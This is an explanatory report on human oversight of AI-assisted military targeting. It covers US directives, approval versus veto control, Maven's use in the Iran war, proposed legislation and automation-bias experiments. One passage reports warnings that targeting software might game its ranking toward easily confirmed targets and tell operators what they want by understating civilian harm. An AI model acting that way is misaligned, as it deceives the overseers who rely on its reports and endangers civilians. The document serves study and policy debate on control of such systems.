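# Human intervention and oversight in AI-assisted security and military decisions

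## What human oversight covers in security and military decisions

Human oversight of AI in security and military work means the arrangements by which people can check what a system proposes or does, can stop it, and are accountable for the result. Armed forces use AI to find and rank targets, intelligence agencies use it to sift intercepted messages, and police forces use it to match faces and pick out suspects. A person usually still makes the final decision, at least formally. The disputes are about how much that person can see, how long they have to decide, and which outsiders can review the decision afterwards or forbid such decisions in advance.

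Public debate tends to conflate two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks a target by itself. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, and a person decides whether to take it. Diplomacy has focused mostly on autonomous weapons, but decision-support systems can also lead to the wrong people being killed if someone approves a recommendation without scrutinising it.

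### One air strike, from first sighting to damage report

Militaries commonly break a strike into six steps, which The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means identifying and locating a possible target, and "target" means deciding whether to hit it and with what.

Suppose an air force is looking for a truck that carries rockets. At the find step, drones and radio intercepts produce more material than analysts can review, so software flags vehicles for them to check. An analyst can reject a bad flag, but nobody is likely to review the vehicles the software passed over. At the identify step, software compares the truck with other records, such as where it has parked and whose phone travels with it, and an analyst can insist on a second source before calling it a target. Israel's Lavender system fits roughly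 at this step, though it deals with people. +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli officers, reported that the military relied on AI-derived target lists on a large scale, with very short checks. The military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

Next, software tracks the truck as it passes under trees or behind buildings, and an operator can notice when the software has started following a different truck on the other side.

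The Cove describes a commander deciding whether to authorise a strike. At 2:47 in the morning, an AI model supplied by a partner country recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's analysts, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours building the picture behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. Part of that time goes on working out whether they are following the partner's standard or Australia's, a question nobody had trained the commander to ask. The commander approves the strike, and it goes cleanly.

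Once the aircraft releases a weapon, the weapon's own software may take over part of the engagement. The Switchblade 600 is an American drone that loiters and then dives on its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that earlier versions could chase a selected target after losing the data link, although operators still flew them most of the way. A person can call off the attack only while the link holds. At the assess step, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person decides whether to strike again or open an inquiry into who died.

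A person can intervene at any of the six steps, but some steps offer a better opportunity than others. When a mistake is made at the identify step, the commander sees a target with a score attached and has no time to question the people who hold most of the information that would expose the mistake. Whether anyone catches it then depends on time, information and training. Police work is similar. Software proposes a face match, an officer decides whether to make an arrest, and a court may examine the match months later.

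### Three categories of weapon, and the "loop"

Most people borrow their definitions from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, issued it to replace a 2012 version.

- An **autonomous weapon system** can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Ukrainian intelligence put the Russian V2U drone of 2025 in this class, and the Israeli Harpy, which hunted radar emitters in the 1990s, arguably belonged there too.
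- An **operator-supervised system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still do a great deal by itself: find candidates, track them, put them in order, time the shot and steer the weapon in.

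Academics and journalists prefer to describe human oversight in terms of a "loop". Just Security roughly equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons, and "human out of the loop" with autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The Pentagon's directive never uses the word "loop", so a promise to keep a human in the loop does not restate Pentagon policy. The directive does not ban any of the three categories, but it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons.

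Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. Under Directive 3000.09, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. This distinction is harder to apply when the tanks move. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the commander or the swarm selected those tanks, and so whether the weapon was semi-autonomous when it fired.

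Decision-support systems mostly fall outside these rules. The Pentagon excluded systems that are not weapon systems from the directive, which seems to leave out standalone targeting software. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue targets to an operator. Whether the directive covers a list of suggested targets could therefore depend on whether the software that produces it is part of the weapon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement was public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

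### Approval control and veto control

The simpler distinction between approval control and veto control matters more to the operator than the category. Under approval control, the system acts only after a person approves, while under veto control it acts unless a person stops it in time.

Anduril, an American defence company, has described its Altius drone in ways that fit both veto control and approval control. It has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which is veto control because the drone can run the whole mission while a person watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call to engage or abort once the drone has found a potential target, which is approval control.

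If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a strike goes ahead under veto control but not under approval control. Speed is the usual reason for accepting that risk. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot approve every shot, and the Pentagon exempts operator-supervised systems from its senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against such attacks. Approval control has its own weakness, since an operator who approves every request provides little more than nominal oversight.

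The Altius also illustrates a disagreement over whether to classify a drone by how it is used or by what it can do. As its crews reportedly run it, the drone is semi-autonomous in Pentagon terms, because they have chosen to require human approval first. In the United Nations transcript of the negotiators' last session, on 4 September 2026, the chair recorded an understanding that their definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with a switchable setting could therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but autonomous under the UN negotiators' definition.

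### Who can intervene, and when

Several people and institutions can intervene in a decision, and the operator is the closest to it. Those further away can stop more operations at once but have less influence over a strike already under way.

| Layer | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | During | One engagement, by withholding a yes or by aborting |
| Commander | Before and during | A strike, a mission, or a unit's use of a system |
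| Departmental reviewer | Before development and before fielding | A type of weapon |
| Legislature | Before, through law and money; after, through inquiries | A programme, a use or a policy |
| Independent body | Mostly after; some intelligence supervisors also approve surveillance in advance | Often nothing directly; it reports to those who can |
| Court | Before, where police or spies need a warrant; otherwise after | A search, a prosecution or a government order; rarely a strike |

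Commanders are expected to catch errors and to answer for the outcome, and they can fail at the first while still doing the second. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters closing in, so he authorised the shot. It went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his own commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His approval did not catch the error, because every source he had agreed, but it did leave someone to answer for the mistake. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. This is one officer's experience and involved no AI, but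 it is a reason not to assume that human approval makes a decision sound.

Departmental reviewers work under less time pressure and can refuse a weapon, but they need staff to do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The audit was part of the independent layer of oversight, but it came after the fact, and the auditors could not fill the vacant posts themselves.

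Legislators can act earlier, before a policy is fixed. When the White House ordered the new directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent written questions with a deadline of 26 June. He first asked how the update would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and his question covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons, which goes further than the directive. A letter can't block a policy by itself, but it can force officials to put their position in writing. Legislation is stronger but takes longer. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the yearly defence bill, the NDAA, to keep lethal force under human authority. The provision isn't binding until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

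Courts seldom rule on a strike itself, but they do rule on the orders and contracts around it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the government retaliated. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied the company's emergency request for a stay on 8 April. Both rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not any use of the models against a target.

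### What the official standards ask for

Governments have tried to summarize what human oversight covers in a short phrase, and several such phrases are in use. All of them assume the same law, which requires a commander to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The phrases are meant to add how much of that work a person must do, but they are vague about this.

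US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon never specified the level or the step at which it applies. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. On a plain reading, a commander could exercise all of this judgment at launch.

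Britain's defence ministry uses more than one wording for the human role. The Cove quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the ministry's 2024 AI rulebook, JSP 936, and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" from the ministry's broader policy. Oversight might mean only watching, while control suggests the power to change what happens. Neither quoted passage specifies when a person must be involved. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". The NATO sentence applies the word "human" only to responsibility, and it doesn't require that anyone be able to stop the system.

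Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which 42 states backed in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. The phrase requires more than a person's formal presence, but it doesn't define what makes control meaningful. In the ninety-second strike, a commander gave approval, a lawyer advised, and responsibility is clear, so the strike would probably meet the American and NATO wordings and the British standard of "oversight". Someone applying meaningful human control would ask whether the commander could have found a mistake in the time available. That is the better question, but the phrase provides no way to answer it.

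Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) said the organisation cared less about the term than about banning weapons that inherently lack such control. States have been gradually moving towards a compromise anyway. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by a group of states, noted "growing convergence" on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

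That is the wording of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, and it comes with instructions. In the draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
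- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or that it disables itself.

This is far more usable than the bare phrases, because an inspector could check most of it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that detail. It also objected that a later draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

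Governments have not settled when people must exercise this judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people may exercise it indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If they may, the UN wording is close to the American wording. Turkey stated at the last session that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The experts adopted their final report by consensus that same day, according to a later United Nations transcript. In November governments pledged to develop rules within two years. They left open whether those rules would be binding, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported.

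## Limiting AI to advice

Armed forces have a simple rule for when a person must exercise judgement, which is that software may propose but only a person may decide. In March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, which *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes, he praised AI tools for cutting work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but the speed makes the promise harder to keep, because a person who receives targets faster has less time to decide on each one.

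### What the rule permits

For weapons, Directive 3000.09 partly puts the rule in writing by requiring designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgment. For decision-support systems, the rule rests largely on doctrine and on assurances from officials. Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and AI that controls it. The Modern War Institute at West Point considers Army doctrine on AI's place in the Army's targeting method underdeveloped.

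Read literally, the rule restricts only the decision itself, and software may do everything that leads up to it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, give an example of how much that can be:

1. Analysts ask a system to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement.
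2. The system returns a ranked list. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property.
3. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system matches available aircraft with munitions, looking for the combination with the least risk to civilians and friendly forces.
4. New intelligence suggests the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area, and the system warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius.
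5. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

Everyone in this example follows the rule, but the commander is choosing between options the software assembled, using a casualty estimate the software produced.

### Maven and the Iran war

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir supplies. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo that Bloomberg saw in March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding.

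Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, GZERO Media (2026) reported, citing the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. Maven displays its results on a digital map, where targeting staff accept or reject them, and the military maintains that a commander always makes the final decision.

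According to Manson, Maven could once process about 1,000 targets a day, and this rose to 5,000 after the military added large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots), including Anthropic's Claude. In testimony to Congress in May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), credited the wider use of AI with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". He was defending his own department's strategy, and the figure does not measure accuracy.

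The war began on 28 February. By 5 March US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. A strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer, because many teams work at the same time and planners had probably prepared many fixed targets before the war. It is also impossible to tell from the total how many of the targets came from Maven. Judging whether people were really deciding would require knowing how many of Maven's proposals they rejected and what they looked at before accepting the others.

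Staffing gives a better sense of the pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several years ago the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people spent an eight-hour shift only checking targets, each target would get almost ten minutes of one person's time if there were 1,000 targets, and less than two minutes if there were 5,000. Some of the 1,980 people no longer needed presumably did clerical work, but others could have noticed that something was wrong.

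### The case for software that advises

Software can compare a proposed target with all 179 feeds, which is more than any staff can read, and it may find the one recent image that shows families living in a supposed barracks. It can also work out whether a smaller bomb would be enough, a check that tired staff might forget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to minimise civilian deaths, while others insist that technology is no substitute for professional judgement.

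The argument that the software reduces deaths is plausible, but it depends on whether commanders use the time they save to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets. The figures from Iran show that they struck a great many targets, but not whether anyone examined them for longer. Faster targeting isn't evidence that the software makes strikes safer. Showing that would require comparing civilian harm per strike with and without the software in similar operations.

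### How advice turns into a decision

Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that advisory AI systems shape a decision before a human considers it. A military can formally keep the rule that AI only advises while the software determines more and more of the outcome.

Filtering is the hardest part to notice because analysts rarely review what the software left out. An omission may be harmless if the software only missed some enemy trucks, but it is more serious if it also left out a report of children playing nearby after scoring it as irrelevant.

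Ranking determines what people look at first and, when time is short, what they skip. A system may also have learned to rank by the wrong measure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of software that ranks easily confirmed, low-value targets above more important ones because its training rewarded confirmation. They also warn of software that gives operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed these kinds of failures in experiments with advanced models. Expecting them in a military system as well is an inference, though a reasonable one.

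Defaults can also influence decisions. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came around to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, but the mechanism is familiar. Accepting a target takes one click, while rejecting it requires a reason and probably some digging. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the pull towards acceptance. The menu of options can have a similar effect. If a system offers three ways to strike and never lists waiting, the commander has to consider waiting unprompted.

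Reviewing many targets makes these problems worse, because a person who would have questioned the tenth target may not question the four-hundredth. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Design can prevent some of the drift. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) relays several proposals by Eli Talbert. Talbert would hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, ensure that the analyst who finds a target is not the commander who authorises the strike, and require a one-sentence reason for each decision. All of these would slow people down by intention, and a military that bought the software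 for its speed may not want them.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The rule that AI may only advise is often a setting, as on the Altius drone. Just Security reports that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous. For those weapons, a military can change the human role by changing doctrine, without building anything new.

The Pentagon approved such a change in April 2026 in an unpublished revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the services share on choosing and attacking targets. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in late June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates each action. The revision envisages systems in which AI could launch certain steps while a human supervises. Wondrasek quotes the new text as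 describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

How much this matters depends on which actions the Pentagon means. Letting software send a drone to take a second look at a truck without asking anyone would do little harm and might even prevent a mistake. But if software starts an attack and a person has a few seconds to object, the military has replaced approval control with veto control where the difference matters most. Amoussou's summary doesn't specify which actions are involved. Wondrasek reads the doctrine as moving commanders from initiating strikes to monitoring them, but the phrases he quotes don't establish that.

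A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the AI tools the department uses do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. This leaves the question open, because the official was describing present tools and the disputed passage concerns future ones. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff added that the revision had taken years and drew on lessons from several operations. Wondrasek also quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", which suggests that its drafters knew of the problem.

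The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a new edition of the service's targeting publication that incorporates updates from the new joint doctrine. Only the 2018 edition of the joint doctrine is public, according to Wondrasek, so outsiders can't check what the Air Force adopted.

Pressure also comes from abroad. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. If he is right, American commanders will be increasingly tempted to treat each human approval as a delay that the enemy doesn't have.

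### Software that escapes the weapons rules

Most decision-support software falls outside Directive 3000.09, which would be the natural place to limit it. In it, the Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows which actions the system will perform and which are left to the operator. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the weapons' technologies and data sources. Standalone software that ranks people or buildings for attack doesn't have to meet these requirements, even though they could have helped the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept".

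Such software was presumably left out because a human still had to decide whether to strike after the software produced its list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed because it treats software that shapes a decision as though it preserved human judgement.

A general-purpose model can therefore be used in targeting without anyone having shown that it is fit for the job. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also could not tell how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the January raid into Venezuela.

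The gap is only partial, because the law of armed conflict applies to a strike regardless of how the target was found, and Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. But that framework had not been developed when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems, with a named person accountable for each engagement and a careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.

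Lawmakers have made similar proposals. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would direct the Pentagon to rewrite the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". In the Senate, Adam Schiff's HALO Act would set standards for AI that identifies, recommends or prioritises targets, according to The Debrief. The long title of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), mentions only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so whether it covers standalone software would depend on how it defines those systems.

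### The House bill on confirming targets

A House bill from July 2026 goes further on one point, because it would require a separate check on each target. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that, for the first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a "non-AI source." The bill's main sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett.

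The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) requires a commander or operator to verify a target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The word "exclusively" weakens this requirement because it allows sources that AI partly generated. A report that software drafted and an analyst corrected would qualify, and an intercepted call that a machine translated and a person summarised probably would too.

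The bill also doesn't require the second source to be independent of the first. Drone video comes from a camera, not from AI, so an analyst could arguably comply by replaying the footage that the software had already used. "Secondary" implies something additional, but the bill doesn't define the word. One could even read "not exclusively generated" as applying only to "data", so that any secondary source would qualify, including another AI model. The sponsors surely didn't intend that, but the Pentagon would write the procedures and so be the first to interpret the words.

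It is also unclear how far the bill covers decision-support systems. It applies to any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", and it doesn't define the latter. If an ordinary bomber strikes a building that Maven proposed as a target, the strike involves an AI-enabled system in the plain sense of the words. But the new section's heading refers to weapons systems, and the duty to verify covers "any target of such system", which fits a missile better than software that recommends targets. Adding a sentence that names such software would settle the question.

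The rule on human decisions is similarly loose. For intentionally lethal uses, the Pentagon would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and that could mean veto control. The bill's text therefore doesn't guarantee that a human decision-maker would "always" be in the loop, although *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Beyer saying it would. The requirement to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force is more useful, since it would make it harder for everyone involved to blame someone else.

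Missile defence is exempt, as are other systems designed to intercept missiles, munitions or other weapons when those weapons are used against the United States or its armed forces. This is sensible because such defences must act quickly, which is also why the Pentagon exempts them. But the exemption might not cover an American counter-drone system that protects an ally's city, unless it counts as a US missile defence system.

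Within a year the Pentagon would have to report to Congress on how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to report how many wrong targets the checks caught, so Congress would have no direct measure of their benefit. According to the official House record, the bill was introduced on 16 July, a day before the sponsors announced it, and went to the Armed Services Committee.

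### What a second source adds, and what it costs

The weak wording is a problem because checking the same data again catches few of the errors that matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, 80 because of bad data, such as an old record that still lists a clinic as a barracks, and 20 because the software misread good data. An analyst who rechecks the same data cannot spot the 80. If she catches four-fifths of the other 20, she removes 16 errors and leaves 84 wrong targets on the list. If she is equally careful but uses a source with a different origin, and catches four-fifths of all the errors, only 20 remain.

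Suppose a share *s* of errors comes from data that both checks use, and the checker catches a share *c* of the errors visible to it. Rechecking the same data removes *c*(1 − *s*) of all errors, while a fully independent check removes *c*. When most errors come from the data, a second reader of the same data adds little, however senior the reader is. Using the same data for both checks also helps an enemy who plants decoys or fakes a sensor reading, because one deception defeats both.

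Independence is a matter of degree. A second analyst looking at the same image is barely independent. A new image from another satellite is better, but not if the same model interprets it, because the model may make the same mistake twice. A soldier with binoculars is better still. Sources that look separate can also share an origin, as when a partner's report is based on the original satellite image. Even independent sources can all be wrong, as they were for Ramos's Ranger platoon.

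A strict ban on AI in the second source would be hard to apply, since software now sorts so much intelligence before anyone reads it. That may be why the sponsors settled for "not exclusively". A better test would be whether the second source contributed to the original recommendation, and whether the person who read that source had already seen the software's answer. An officer could check both in the records of a strike.

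Confirming targets properly takes time. If each one takes an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts. Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day would require more than three hundred shifts daily. Someone also has to collect the information, and a drone sent to confirm one target can't watch another. A military that insisted on proper confirmation would have to hire many more analysts or strike fewer targets, and it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for.

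The delay is acceptable for most fixed targets. Analysts can confirm a bridge or a headquarters weeks before a war, provided they look again shortly before the strike in case its use has changed. A moving target such as a rocket truck may be gone in ten minutes, so insisting on a second source sometimes means letting it go and accepting that it may fire. Troops under fire may have even less time, and the House bill exempts them only when the system in question intercepts incoming weapons. But they can often see who is shooting at them, and a radio call from someone looking at the target would satisfy the bill in seconds.

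## What a person needs in order to catch a machine's error

A second source helps only if the person who reads it can recognise a mistake, has time to act on it and is willing to object. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to define what such a person needs. Researchers have begun to test how cadets and soldiers respond to bad advice from software, and the results vary more than one would expect from the usual warnings about automation bias.

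### Four conditions for an effective check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view, a person can do that reliably only with all of the following:

- Causal power, meaning that the person can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if everyone ignores objections by default.
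- Epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough to see that something is wrong and what would put it right.
- Self-control, meaning that the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

The commander in the ninety-second strike could have refused and presumably wanted to make the right decision, but knew very little about why the target scored 0.94. By this test, the check was probably ineffective. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person must meet the first three conditions to be morally responsible for an outcome. A military can still hold the commander to account under its own rules, but on this view it would be blaming someone it had not equipped to do the job.

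Time and competence affect whether a reviewer meets the four conditions, so they aren't listed separately. A reviewer with only a few seconds can't learn enough to judge, and has no power if the option to refuse disappears in a split second. Competence includes knowing the subject, such as what a field clinic looks like from above, and how the software tends to fail.

Freedom to disagree with a system depends largely on the organisation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may stop overruling it when they expect the decision to be hard to explain. Talbert's proposal of a one-sentence reason for every decision avoids this, because approvals need a reason too. Conflicting duties are another obstacle, since an officer whose superiors want more targets is badly placed to reject targets.

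Even a conscientious reviewer may miss the same things the software does. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that looks for threats by how people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. If the officer also finds the walk suspicious, he or she has no reason to check again. Greipl thinks the law of armed conflict assumes an unrealistically rational decision-maker, and that giving people more time may help but probably won't be enough.

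### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, one that covers the whole system, not only the person at the screen. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, quotes the test's two conditions.

Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". A drone hunting the rocket truck would meet this condition in one respect if it held its fire when a school bus pulled up beside the truck. Tracing requires the system's actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" by at least one person who designed or uses it. The system could fail this condition even though everyone involved was competent, if the engineers understood only the software and the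 officers only the war.

This test reveals problems that a test of the reviewer alone would miss. Software that ranks targets by how easy they are to confirm isn't tracking the right reasons, even if the officer who reads the list is very careful. But the test is hard to apply because someone has to decide whose moral reasons count. A system could respond well to a commander's wish to protect troops but poorly to a legal adviser's concern for people near the target.

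### How often people accept bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment with a military task. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that they believed came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

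Experience with AI made a modest difference. In rounds with AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence in AI. But some of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Also, few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on it correctly.

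Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to work out the answer, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while this belief made little difference to the public.

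*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

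Several differences could explain the gap between cadets and radiologists: the cadets committed to an answer before receiving advice, their adviser had no record of success, and the aircraft followed a clear rule. Targeting staff are probably more like the radiologists, because they view ambiguous images alongside suggestions from software that is usually right. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reliable system gives people good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. After a long run without mistakes, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

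*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments in which the advice was random. Participants in a simulation identified people as enemies or civilian allies, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which is the safer tendency.

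The strongest evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than human intelligence officers, and that the difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

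Being wary of AI is different from catching its errors. An officer who rejects more AI-recommended strikes overall will stop some bad ones and some good ones, and comparing approval rates can't show whether the officer told them apart.

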